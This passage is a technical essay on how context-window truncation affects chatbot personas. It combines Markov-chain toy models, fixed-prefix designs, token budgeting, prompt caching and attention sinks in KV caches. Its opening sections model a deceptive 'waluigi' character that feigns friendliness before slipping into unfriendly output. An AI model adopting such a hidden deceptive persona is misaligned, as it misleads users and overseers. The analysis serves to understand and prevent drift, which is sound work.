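The same arithmetic applies to a persona that might be hiding something. Nardo's toy model has a friendly token F and an unfriendly token U. The language model assigns a probability to each of two characters having written the text. Nardo calls them "luigi" and "waluigi", after the Nintendo characters.

In one version of the model, the friendly character always prints F. The deceptive character pretends to be friendly as long as the window contains no U, but at each step it slips and prints U with probability *e*. Once the window contains a U, it prints only U.

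Let *w* be the probability that the model gives to the deceptive character before it has seen any text. Take *w* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, which are illustrative values rather than Nardo's. A friendly character is certain to fill a window of *k* tokens with Fs, while a deceptive one does so with a probability of 0.9ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a window of *k* Fs comes from the deceptive character is

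*q* = *w*(0.9)ᵏ / [(1 − *w*) + *w*(0.9)ᵏ].

The next token is U only if the character is deceptive and slips, so its probability is *e* × *q*. With a window of two tokens, *q* is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.448, and the chance of a U is about 4.5%. The whole chain then has just four states:

| Current window | Next is FF | Next is FU | Next is UF | Next is UU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
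| FU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| UF | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chain can go from FF to FU and from there to UU, but never back. UU is therefore an absorbing state, and the stationary distribution puts all its probability on UU. Nardo reached the same conclusion for every window length, finding that the chain ends with a window full of Us wherever it starts.

A longer window makes the first U much rarer. The table starts from a window that is already full of Fs.

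| Window length *k* | Probability *q* that the character is deceptive | Chance of U per token | Mean wait for the first U | Chance of a U within 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.6% | 3.96% | 25 tokens | 98% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.08% | 92 tokens | 66% |
| 50 | 0.51% | 0.051% | 1,950 tokens | 5% |

For these values, the mean wait is 10 × (1 + 0.9⁻ᵏ) tokens. For long enough windows, the wait roughly doubles with every six or seven tokens added to the window. A window of 100 tokens gives a mean wait of about 376,000 tokens. With GPT-3's 2,048-token window, the mean wait would be around 10⁹⁵ tokens, so the slip would never happen in practice, even though it is certain in theory.

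### Why deletion makes the slip certain

Without deletion, the chance of ever seeing a U is exactly 0.5 for a conversation that starts from nothing. The chance of seeing only Fs in the first *n* tokens is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0.5 as *n* grows but never falls below it. With deletion, the chance of eventually seeing a U is 1.

The difference comes from whether evidence accumulates. Each new F is evidence that the character is friendly, and it multiplies the odds of the deceptive character by 0.9. If the software keeps every token, those odds are less than one in a billion after 200 Fs, and they keep falling fast enough that the model may never print a U.

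Under sliding-window deletion, the evidence stops accumulating once the window is full. Every new F lowers the odds by a tenth, but the software deletes an old F at the same time, which cancels the change. The odds are therefore the same after a million F tokens as after the first *k*. The model has the same small chance of printing a U at every step, so it is certain to print one eventually if the number of steps is unlimited.

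Deleting the earliest tokens makes no difference until the window is full. With a window of 50 tokens, about 49.7% of conversations have already produced a U by then. Almost all the others would stay friendly forever if the software kept the whole text, but with deletion they turn unfriendly too, after another 1,950 tokens on average.

A single U, unlike an F, shows that the character is deceptive, because the friendly character never prints one. After that, the deceptive character prints new Us faster than the software deletes the old ones, so the window always contains evidence of the deception. If truncation instead protected an opening token that identified the character as friendly, that evidence would also stay in the window permanently.

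### How much depends on the assumptions

The toy model doesn't measure any real system, and its results depend heavily on the values we choose. If developers trained a model to give the deceptive character a prior probability of 1% instead of 50%, the mean wait with a 20-token window would rise from 92 tokens to about 8,150.

As *e*, the deceptive character's slip rate, increases, the average wait for a U first shortens and then becomes much longer. With a prior of 50% and a window of 20, the wait is 222 tokens if the character slips 1% of the time, 92 if it slips 10% of the time, and about two million if it slips half the time. A character that slips half the time would almost certainly have produced a U within 20 tokens, so a window of 20 Fs practically rules it out. In this model, deletion is most dangerous when the deceptive character is hard to tell apart from the friendly one over the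 length of a window.

Korbak thought the toy model implausible because a deceptive character could always go back to behaving well. We can allow this by letting the deceptive character print F 10% of the time even when a U is visible. The character then looks friendly again only after *k* Fs in a row have pushed the last U out of the window. With a window of four tokens, this takes about 11,000 tokens on average, whereas the next slip comes after an average of 25. The window would contain only Fs about 0.2% of the time.

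Korbak is right that the unfriendly state would no longer be absorbing, but in this example this hardly affects the long-run result. The imbalance also gets worse as the window grows. Each extra token in the window multiplies the wait for a return to friendliness by about ten, while for long windows it lengthens the wait for a slip by only about 11%. Nardo made a similar but more general argument that a longer window contains more evidence, which makes the model more confident about the current character and harder to move out of an absorbing state.

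The toy differs from a real chat in bigger ways. A real model has more than two characters to choose from, and no single word proves that one of them was lying all along, since a rude sentence might be a joke, a quotation or a mistake. Real text also carries evidence about what came before it. If a window begins in the middle of a friendly argument about sails, a real model can infer that the conversation has been going on for a while, whereas the toy model treats the window as the whole history.

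Nardo conjectured that deceptive characters form absorbing sets, but added that they aren't the only such sets or even the most likely ones, since a model could just as well get stuck repeating "the dog and". Experiments are needed to find out which of these states real models tend to fall into. A model can drift towards them even while its system prompt is still in the window.

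## What keeping a fixed prefix changes

If the window holds *K* tokens and the software keeps the first *s* fixed, only the other *k* = *K* − *s* tokens can change. The prefix can keep influencing the model however long the conversation gets, so two chats with different system prompts may never become alike.

### Each prefix has its own long-run behaviour

A conversation that starts with one fixed prefix can never reach a window that starts with another. The Markov chain of window states therefore splits into separate chains, one for each prefix.

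Zekri and colleagues' proof that there is only one stationary distribution assumes that the software can delete the first token. With a fixed prefix it can't, so the proof covers the chain for each prefix separately but not all the chains together. It still covers each chain because we can treat the prefix as part of the network, and the softmax gives every token some chance of coming next. Each prefix therefore has its own stationary distribution, and in the long run the model's output depends on the prefix but no longer on the text that first followed it.

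Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use a similar set-up to compare two ways of steering a model towards higher-rated outputs. They fix a prompt *x*, define the state as *x* plus the most recent tokens, and assume that the chain can get from any state to any other. This assumption can hold only among states with the same prompt, because no step changes *x*.

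A very small model shows the difference between the rules. Its window holds two tokens, and its vocabulary has only A (for "arr", pirate talk) and H (for "hereby", legal talk). These are invented probabilities:

| Window | Chance that the next token is A |
|---|---|
| A, A | 90% |
| A, H | 60% |
| H, A | 40% |
| H, H | 10% |

Under sliding-window deletion, half the output is A in the long run, whether the chat starts with two As or two Hs. In both cases, the chance of an A is within one percentage point of 50% after about 30 tokens.

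If the software keeps A fixed as the first token, only the second can change. The next token is A 90% of the time after an A and 60% of the time after an H. The long-run share *x* of As must satisfy *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*), which gives 86%. If the software fixes H instead, the share is 14%. The network and its probabilities are the same in all three cases, and the difference between the two prefixes persists however long the text gets.

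The gap can be small, though. If a model mostly ignores its system prompt, two different prompts will have nearly the same stationary distribution.

Sliding-window deletion can also let different openings cause permanent differences if some tokens have no chance of appearing. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that a model that always picks the most likely token eventually enters a repeating cycle, because there are only finitely many possible windows and one must recur. Different openings can lead to different cycles.

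### A prefix that makes failure impossible

The commenter who proposed the second rule in 2023 illustrated it by adding a token, L, to the two-character model in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. In that model, F is the friendly token and U is the unfriendly token, which reveals a deceptive character. L stands for "luigi", the friendly character. The model never generates L, but whenever L is in the window, the model assigns probability 1 to the friendly character and generates F.

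If a three-token window contains L, F, F, the next token is certain to be F. Sliding-window deletion then removes L and leaves F, F, F, so the model has to infer the character from the Fs alone. With the values used earlier (even odds on the two characters and a 10% slip rate), each new token now has a 4.2% chance of being U. The first U arrives after about 24 tokens on average, and the window then fills with Us permanently. The same happens in a 51-token window, but the first U takes an average of about 2,170 tokens to arrive after L disappears.

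If the software keeps L as the fixed prefix, it deletes the F after L instead, and the window is L, F, F again. The model gets the same input at every step, so it prints F forever.

A single fixed token determines whether the rest of the window ends up as all Fs or all Us. A fixed L would even repair a window that had already gone wrong. If L stands in front of 50 Us, the model still prints F, and after 50 tokens the last U has dropped out. If the software fixes an ordinary F there instead, the model eventually makes a mistake, and the window ends up as that F followed only by Us.

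The commenter suggested that a special token marking text as good might serve as L. An ordinary system prompt is weaker, because a model given the prompt "you are friendly and honest" can still assign some probability to a character who is neither. The softmax also never gives any token a probability of exactly 1, so even with a very strong prefix, a real model would have a small chance of outputting something other than F.

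### A prefix that only delays failure

Suppose the prefix lowers the model's prior probability *w* for the deceptive character from 50% to 1%, without ruling that character out. If the free part of the window is full of *k* Fs and the deceptive character slips at rate *e*, the mean wait for the first U is

(1/*e*) × [1 + ((1 − *w*)/*w*) × (1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ].

With 50 free tokens and a slip rate of 10%, the wait is about 1,950 tokens for a prior of 50% and about 192,000 tokens for a prior of 1%. The lower prior reduces the chance of at least one U over the next 10,000 tokens from 99.4% to about 5%, so the weak prefix is nearly as good as L for a conversation of that length.

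Keeping the prefix still doesn't change the long-run result. A low prior can't outweigh the proof that a single U provides, so in the stationary distribution the free window is full of Us under either prior. If the software deletes the prefix while the window is still friendly, the chance of a U at each step immediately rises roughly a hundredfold, though a user might see no change for another couple of thousand tokens.

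The hundredfold comparison keeps the free part at 50 tokens. In practice, deleting the prefix makes room for more text, and in this model more Fs are more evidence of friendliness. The next table gives the mean wait under each rule with 50 free tokens next to the prefix.

| Length of the prefix | Software keeps the prefix | Fs take the place of the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 192,000 tokens | 2,170 tokens |
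| 10 tokens | 192,000 tokens | 5,570 tokens |
| 44 tokens | 192,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| 60 tokens | 192,000 tokens | 1,080,000 tokens |

This weak prefix has about the same effect as 44 Fs, so a prefix with the same effect that took up more room than 44 Fs would be a poor use of the window. I wouldn't apply this number to real chats, because the toy model treats every F as new evidence. A real reply in a friendly tone partly copies the one before, so it adds less.

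Pakniyat derives a more general limit on the chance that a model makes no errors. Suppose that after any run of correct claims, the next claim has a probability of at least *α* of being wrong. The chance that the first *M* claims are all correct is then at most (1 − *α*)ᴹ, which approaches zero as *M* grows. A weak prefix makes *α* smaller, but only a prefix like L makes it zero. Pakniyat points out that this limit applies to a history with no errors. A later claim can still correct an earlier one, so a model that is certain to make an error eventually may still be right most of the time.

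### Losing and regaining the persona

To allow for recovery, we can reduce the chat to two states, in which the model is either on-persona or off it. At each token, an on-persona model loses the persona with probability *a*, and an off-persona model regains it with probability *b*. In the long run, losses and recoveries must balance. If *x* is the share of time off-persona, then *a*(1 − *x*) = *bx*, and so

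*x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A prefix can help by making losses rarer, by making recoveries more frequent, or both. The rates below are invented.

| Rule | Loss rate *a* | Recovery rate *b* | Long-run share off-persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window deletion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 80% |
| Fixed prefix that only lowers *a* | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 29% |
| Fixed prefix that only raises *b* | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
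| Fixed prefix that does both | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, while the share in a short conversation depends mostly on *a*. A model that starts on-persona would be off-persona for about 20% of its first 1,000 tokens with the rates in the first row, and about 2% with those in the last.

If *b* is zero, the long-run share is 100% no matter how small *a* is, as with the weak prefix above. Recovery is possible in the version of the toy model where the deceptive character sometimes prints F even after a slip. With four free tokens, a prefix that lowers the prior from 50% to 1% raises the share of time the window is all Fs from about 0.2% to 12%. The increase comes entirely from rarer slips, because a visible U still outweighs the prior and so the prefix doesn't help recovery.

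A real system prompt could plausibly affect both rates. While the model is in character, the prompt and the recent replies both help keep it there. After it has slipped, its recent replies make the wrong persona more likely, and the prompt may be the only text left in the window that counteracts them. Once sliding-window deletion has removed the prompt, the model would have to recover through its training, a remark from the user, or chance.

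Some measurements suggest that drift doesn't steadily worsen over a conversation. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules about length, format and tone, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each turn, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard of good behaviour. The divergence rose and fell without growing steadily, and when it was high at one turn, it tended to fall at the next. They interpret this tendency as a restoring force.

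That interpretation goes a little beyond the data. If a quantity fluctuates at random around a constant level, an unusually high value will also tend to be followed by a lower one. Pure noise gives a slope of about −1 in a regression of each change on the current level, and the slopes Dongre and colleagues found for two Llama models were −1.05 and −1.43. So the experiment is decent evidence that drift didn't accumulate over eight turns, but weaker evidence that anything was pulling the models back. The system prompt also contained the rules, and eight turns are too few to push it out of the window. It is unknown how much lower the recovery rate would have been without the prompt.

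*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) gives a reason to expect slow recovery. Each reply contains the model's guesses about what the user wants. Those guesses stay in the context and shape later ones, so the model's replies depend less and less on the user's latest message. Yao imagines an assistant that keeps urging an exhausted user to finish a report, treating each refusal as a request for an easier way to do it. The paper has no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If Yao is right, *b* would fall the longer a model has been off-persona, and the two-state formula would overestimate how quickly a model recovers from a long lapse.

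### What a fixed prefix does not protect

A fixed prefix protects only the text inside it from being dropped when the context window fills. In the following table, the prefix is the system prompt.

| Text | Sliding-window deletion | Fixed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | lost first | kept |
| Persona the user set in the first message | lost | lost sooner |
| Facts and agreements from early turns | lost unless someone repeats them | lost sooner unless someone repeats them |
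| Mistaken early replies | lost | lost sooner |
| Outdated instructions in the system prompt | lost first | kept |
| Recent conversation | latest *K* tokens | latest *K* − *s* tokens |

Keeping a fixed prefix of *s* tokens means the text after it starts to disappear *s* tokens sooner than it would under sliding-window deletion. For example, with a 1,500-token system prompt as the prefix, the user's first message starts to disappear 1,500 tokens sooner.

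This matters most to users who set the persona themselves, for example with "talk like a pirate from now on". Sliding-window deletion drops the system prompt first, which leaves the user's request without competition for a while. A fixed system prompt that asks for a polite general assistant stays after the request is dropped and may then pull the model back to the default. In the formula, the prefix could raise *a* for the persona the user wants.

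Dropping early turns also removes the facts and agreements in them, such as a nut allergy the user mentioned in the second turn, a budget the user and the model agreed on in the fifth, or an informal tone they settled into without anyone asking for it. Keeping the system prompt preserves none of these, because it was written before the conversation began.

The model's own replies can also contain information that exists nowhere else. When a user writes "sharpen sentence 2", for example, the sentence is in a draft the model wrote. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested removing all of a model's earlier messages while keeping the system message and everything the user wrote. Every model tested scored 0% on a set of telecom tasks that required software tools, because the results of its tool calls were removed along with its messages. Truncation is less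 drastic because it removes only the oldest turns, but the test shows that an intact system prompt can't make up for lost tool results.

Losing earlier turns often does little harm in ordinary chat. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer later messages from real conversations with either the full history or a shortened one, then used GPT-5 to compare the answers. Keeping only the latest exchange often did as well as keeping everything, with roughly an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any earlier turn. Deleting the whole history lowered quality substantially. These results are averages over many messages, so they can hide individual failures, such as a bad answer caused by deleting the turn where the user mentioned an allergy.

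The gap after a fixed prefix can also make a conversation less coherent. Suppose the prompt tells a support assistant to greet the customer and ask for an order number. By turn 40, the software has deleted both the greeting and the number. The instruction is still in the context, but nothing shows that it was carried out, so the model may greet the customer and ask for the number again. Sliding-window deletion would have removed the instruction as well.

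### The case for letting the opening go

Sliding-window deletion doesn't require anyone to decide which text is important, so nobody can protect the wrong passage by mistake. It suits uses without a natural prefix, such as continuing a story or a log, where there is no more reason to keep the first paragraph than the fiftieth. It also leaves the whole window for recent text.

Dropping old text also helps by removing unwanted influences on later replies. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes "context pollution" as outdated or contradictory text that continues to affect a model's replies after the user's intent has changed. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code without the old reply in its context, but with it, the model carried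 over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug.

The effect can be large. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a test on coding tasks in which a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% of the tasks with the full history, and 64.4% when software replaced the history with a restatement of the user's requests and the sound parts of the earlier work. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller.

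These results support deleting old replies, which a fixed-prefix rule also does, and slightly sooner. Sliding-window deletion is better only when the unwanted influence is in the prefix. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to mention a discount that ended yesterday, or to use a pirate voice that the user has asked it to drop. That prompt will influence every new reply if the software always keeps it. In an extreme case, the recovery version of the toy model is permanently certain that the character is deceptive if a U is fixed at the front. Sliding-window deletion eventually removes that U, so the model can recover.

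However, waiting for truncation to remove a mistake is slow. In a million-token window, an early mistake could remain for thousands of turns, and by then the model may have repeated it in newer replies that truncation would not yet remove. *Mutable Transcripts* proposes letting users correct or remove earlier turns, which works immediately wherever the mistake is in the conversation. Developers can similarly fix an outdated system prompt by rewriting the prefix, and the model then moves towards the long-run behaviour that the new prefix produces.

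## Setting up a fixed prefix: what to keep, where to cut and what it costs

A developer setting up a fixed prefix has to choose the text that stays, work out how much room it leaves for the conversation, and write code that deletes old turns without damaging the rest. The size of each cut also affects the cost, because providers charge less for opening text they have recently processed. People who run a model themselves can delete its stored results for old turns instead of the text. This is faster, but it can make the output incoherent or make the model follow the prefix's instructions less reliably.

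### Choosing what to fix

The prefix should contain whatever the model would still need if only the latest few exchanges remained. For most products, that means the persona, the standing rules and the tool definitions. A tool definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, and without it the model has no information that the tool exists. Developers often supply these definitions in a separate field, but the definitions still take up room in the window.

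Rules for rare situations, such as the rule that the pirate must not recommend doses of medicine, need this protection most, because the recent replies may show no sign of them.

Example exchanges can also be worth keeping in the prefix if the persona's style is easier to show than to describe. They take up as much room as real exchanges of the same length. The software has to mark them as part of the prefix, or it will treat them as the oldest turns of the conversation and drop them first.

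Users sometimes give lasting information, such as a nut allergy or a request to talk like a pirate. The program can copy it into the prefix, preferably at the end, so that the text before it stays the same between requests. Anything that changes often, such as the current time, is better placed near the latest message.

### Counting tokens and reserving room for the reply

The developer subtracts the longest permitted reply from the window to get the input budget. The prefix comes out of that budget first, and the rest is left for the conversation.

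The token count has to come from the tokenizer of the model in use and should include role labels and tool definitions as well as the visible text. It also needs repeating when the model changes. For example, text that took 2,000 tokens before could take as many as 2,700 with the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7.

### Deleting whole turns

The safest unit to delete is a whole turn, meaning a user's message and everything after it up to the next user message. The remaining history then starts with a user message, as it does in Google's Live API. Microsoft's 2023 sample code works backwards through single messages and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, so the history it keeps can begin with a reply to a deleted question.

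A comment in that code suggests the loop could skip a message that is too long and go on adding smaller, older ones. This would use the space better, but it could keep a user's "yes" and drop the question it answered.

Cutting only between whole turns usually also keeps tool calls and their results together, because both normally come between one user message and the next. If a cut separates them, the context may contain a result without the call that produced it, or a call without its result. Some interfaces also reject a history with unmatched calls.

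There are two exceptions. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls after a single user message, so that one turn exceeds the budget. The program then has to cut inside the turn, removing each call together with its result. With OpenAI's Realtime API, a user can keep talking while a tool runs, so the result may arrive several turns after the call. The program should keep the turn containing the call until the result arrives, and later delete that turn and the result together.

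The following pseudocode assumes that no turn exceeds the budget by itself and that every tool result arrives within its turn:

```
budget = window - longest_reply
start  = 0                     # saved between requests

before each request:
    # history is a list of turns, each beginning with a user message
    if tokens(prefix + latest turn) > budget:
        stop and report an error

    if tokens(prefix + history[start:]) > budget:
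        while tokens(prefix + history[start:]) > ratio * budget
              and more than one turn remains:
            start = start + 1

    send prefix + history[start:]
```

The first check prevents the failure in Ollama 0.5.13, where one very long user message could push out the system message. A program should report the problem instead of sending the request without the persona.

The "ratio" sets how far the program cuts the window once it exceeds the budget. At 1, the program deletes just enough turns to fit. At a lower value, it deletes more, so the next cut comes later. The program must save "start" between turns. If it instead rebuilds the window from the complete transcript each time, the transcript will always be too long, and it will make a new cut at every turn.

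Developers can often free space before they delete any turns. Microsoft's sample conference app looks up relevant talks and attaches their descriptions to the user's question. For "is there a talk on gradle", it attached six descriptions totaling 1,795 tokens, although only one talk answered the question. The revised code keeps descriptions only with the latest question. The short question and answer stay in the conversation, but the app would have to look up the other five talks again if the user asked about them.

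### A worked budget

OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* give the limits for gpt-realtime, its speech model with a much smaller context window than the leading text models. Suppose a voice assistant has 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each exchange uses 300 tokens.

| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Context window | 32,768 |
| Longest reply | 4,096 |
| Input budget | 28,672 |
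| Instructions and tools | 2,000 |
| Room for conversation | 26,672 |

The conversation has room for 88 exchanges, which take up 26,400 tokens. The 89th would exceed the budget by 28 tokens, so the service would have to make its first cut then. A session can last up to 60 minutes, so a conversation reaches that point only if exchanges take less than about 41 seconds each.

OpenAI allows up to 16,384 tokens of instructions and tools, which is half the window. A developer who used all 16,384 would have room for only 40 exchanges before the first cut.

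The input limit is slightly uncertain. The documentation for an OpenAI library gives 28,224 tokens for a model with the same window and reply limit, 448 fewer than the developer notes give, and doesn't explain the difference. With the lower limit, 87 exchanges fit. That figure is safer to plan with for a developer who needs to know exactly what the model receives.

The service deletes the oldest messages by default. The instructions are a session setting with their own limit, so this budget assumes they stay. A developer can turn deletion off, but an overlong input then causes an error.

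### Why cutting more can cost less

If the software deletes just enough text to fit, the window stays nearly full, and the software has to cut again at almost every exchange. This keeps as much recent text as possible but makes prompt caching less effective.

With prompt caching, a provider reuses its earlier work on the opening of a request, up to the first token that differs from a previous request. In a growing conversation, each request begins with the whole of the previous one, so the provider only needs to process the newest exchange. Cutting text from the middle moves everything after it forward, so the provider can reuse only its work on the text before the cut.

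In the example, a request with 88 exchanges contains 28,400 tokens. Just after a cut, only the 2,000 tokens of instructions match the previous request, so the service has to process the other 26,400 again. Without a fixed prefix, truncation would remove the instructions first and nothing would match. A longer prefix saves more reprocessing, and a 16,384-token prefix would make up more than half of a full input.

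OpenAI offers a "retention ratio" to make cuts less frequent. At 0.8, the service removes 20% of the context at once. The developer notes don't specify whether the ratio applies to the whole input, including the instructions, or only to the conversation after them. A cut frees about 5,734 tokens in the first case, enough for 19 exchanges, and about 5,334 in the second, enough for nearly 18. Cutting at whole messages can change either number of exchanges by about one.

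| | Just enough | 0.8 of the whole input | 0.8 of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between cuts | 1 | about 19 | about 18 |
| Exchanges kept in the window | 88 | about 70 to 88 | about 71 to 88 |
| Tokens to process again or for the first time, average per exchange | about 26,400 | about 1,400 | about 1,500 |

The larger cuts reduce the uncached text by a factor of nearly 20, but leave the model with about 10% less conversation on average. How much money this saves depends on the discount for cached tokens. If, hypothetically, they cost a tenth of the usual price, the input for each exchange would cost about a seventh as much as with minimal cuts.

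A lower ratio, such as the default of about one half in Google's Live API, makes cuts even rarer but removes more of the conversation each time. If the persona depends partly on the model's earlier replies, a large cut removes many of them at once, so any change in tone is most likely right after the cut.

OpenAI's library documentation adds that developers can set a lower token limit for the whole conversation to control costs. This also saves money on the exchanges between cuts, because every request is shorter. Both savings come from discarding parts of the conversation, so they suit a voice assistant that answers separate questions better than one that helps a customer through a long application.

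### Deleting text and deleting from the KV cache

The truncation described so far removes text before the model processes it. The software that runs the model can instead delete the model's stored results for the text after processing.

Most chat models are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier tokens. At each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model compares the latest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the values. Most layers have several attention heads, which do this separately and can give weight to different tokens.

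The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 16 GB, which is a reason to delete entries. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia estimate about four times as much, 524 KB per token or roughly 64 GB in total, because they assume 32 sets of keys and values in each layer, while the released model has 8.

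To remove the oldest 1,000 tokens, the software can delete either their text or their entries in the KV cache. If it deletes the text, the model computes new keys and values for the remaining tokens, as if the deleted text had never existed. Deleting the cache entries avoids this computation because the remaining tokens keep their old keys and values.

The remaining tokens are the same in both cases, but their stored keys and values differ. Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value depend partly on the tokens before it, so an entry computed while the system prompt was present can retain some of the prompt's influence after the software deletes the prompt's own entries. The analysis of sliding-window deletion as a Markov chain assumed that the window's text determines what comes next, which is no longer exactly true once the software deletes the oldest entries from a KV cache.

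### Attention sinks and the StreamingLLM experiment

Deleting the oldest entries from the KV cache can ruin a model's output, largely regardless of the deleted text's content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to attention sinks, the first few tokens, which receive a large share of attention in many models even when they are meaningless. In all but the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often directed more than half of its attention to the first token.

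One explanation for the heavy attention on the first token is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to distribute all its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models learn during training to put the excess on the first token because every later token can attend to it.

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token and divides the remaining 40% among the others. If the software deletes the first token's entry, the softmax makes each of the other weights 2.5 times as large so that they total 100%. Text that the head gave little weight to now strongly affects its output, and this happens in many heads and layers at once.

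Xiao and colleagues tested this by measuring Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a 65,000-token book. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The figure for recomputation comes from the 2024 version of their paper.

| What the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens, with older entries deleted from the KV cache | 5,158 |
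| Latest tokens, with keys and values recomputed from the text | 5.43 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020, from the KV cache | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and latest 1,020 tokens, from the KV cache | 5.60 |

Recomputation works because the model reads the shortened text afresh, so a different token comes first and can serve as the sink. A developer who sends shortened text to a hosted API therefore doesn't normally have to think about attention sinks.

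Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM keeps the cache entries for the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It renumbers positions within the cache, so tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 take positions 0 to 6. The method was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the window for every new token, and perplexity remained stable over four million tokens.

The size of the collapse varied greatly between models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, deleting the first entries raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B. For Llama-2-7B, with a cache of 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens kept, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Keeping eight was barely better than keeping four.

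### Four tokens do not preserve a persona

StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens of the text, so it resembles a fixed prefix, but four tokens are too few to hold a persona. They might contain only a start marker and the words "You are a". Keeping them holds the attention weights close to normal, so that the model continues to write fluently, and the experiment with line breaks shows that they don't need to contain words for this to work. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes the method as entirely position-based, because it discards everything between the first tokens and the recent ones regardless of content.

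Xiao and colleagues also measured what happens to a fact after its entry has left the cache. They gave Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct a long series of lines and asked questions about earlier ones. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the model answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, but none when it was 2,300 tokens back. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, it still answered 61.6% correctly at 2,300 tokens, so the longer distance alone didn't cause the failure. Any traces the deleted text left in the remaining entries were too weak to recover an exact answer. The researchers didn't measure whether a tone survives better in this experiment, but relying on such traces to preserve a rule would be unwise.

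Another test compared ways of dividing about 3,500 tokens between the beginning and end of a long input. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 when it kept the first four tokens and 18.2 when it kept the first 1,750. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower score to the loss of the initial prompt. Simply truncating the text to 1,750 tokens at each end gave 18.7. For summaries of news articles, the gap between keeping four initial tokens and keeping 1,750 was much smaller, at 25.5 against 25.9.

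To preserve a persona in the KV cache, the software has to keep the entries for the entire system prompt. A 2,000-token system prompt needs 2,000 protected entries, and its first few tokens also act as the attention sink.

### Attention sinks in newer models

The 2023 experiment used older models, and several newer ones have a different attention mechanism. According to MIT HAN Lab's August 2025 article *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have an extra learned number in each attention head's softmax, which lets the head give less than its full attention to the text. This number is part of the model rather than the conversation, so truncation can't delete it.

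Other models have a gate, a small component that can reduce a head's output when that output isn't useful. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) names Qwen3-Next as an example. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a separate gate for each head reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate with one score shared across heads reduced it only to 30.1%. The same paper cautions that this evidence covers contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model with 15 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the larger models and longer windows now in use.

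These changes should make a model less dependent on its first tokens, but deleting those tokens may still be unsafe. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a modified softmax that also allowed a head to give less than its full attention. Its perplexity still rose from about 18 to more than 29,000 when they removed all the initial tokens. That model had only 160 million parameters, and its softmax had no learned number like the one in gpt-oss, so the result doesn't show that newer models fail, but it is a reason to test them.

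The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks are mostly on the first token but also often appear on full stops and line breaks. It says that models develop sinks during their initial training, which explains why a system prompt can't remove them.

### Context shift in llama.cpp

The open-source program llama.cpp runs language models on people's own computers and offers a version of KV-cache deletion called context shift. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual, the server's "--context-shift" option is off by default, and its "--keep" option sets how many tokens of the initial prompt to protect, with a default of 0.

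A copy of the change *server : remove self-extend features (#9860)* contains the code for the shift. When the window is full, the server keeps the number of tokens set by "--keep", plus a start marker if the model uses one. It then deletes the older half of the remaining KV cache entries, unless the developer specifies a different amount, and renumbers the positions of the rest.

Suppose the window holds 8,192 tokens and the developer protects the whole 1,500-token system prompt. The first shift deletes about 3,350 tokens of conversation and leaves about 4,850 tokens in the window. If the developer turns on context shift but leaves "--keep" at 0, the first shift deletes about 4,100 tokens from the start, including the system prompt. The start marker may still act as an attention sink, so the model could continue writing fluently without its persona.

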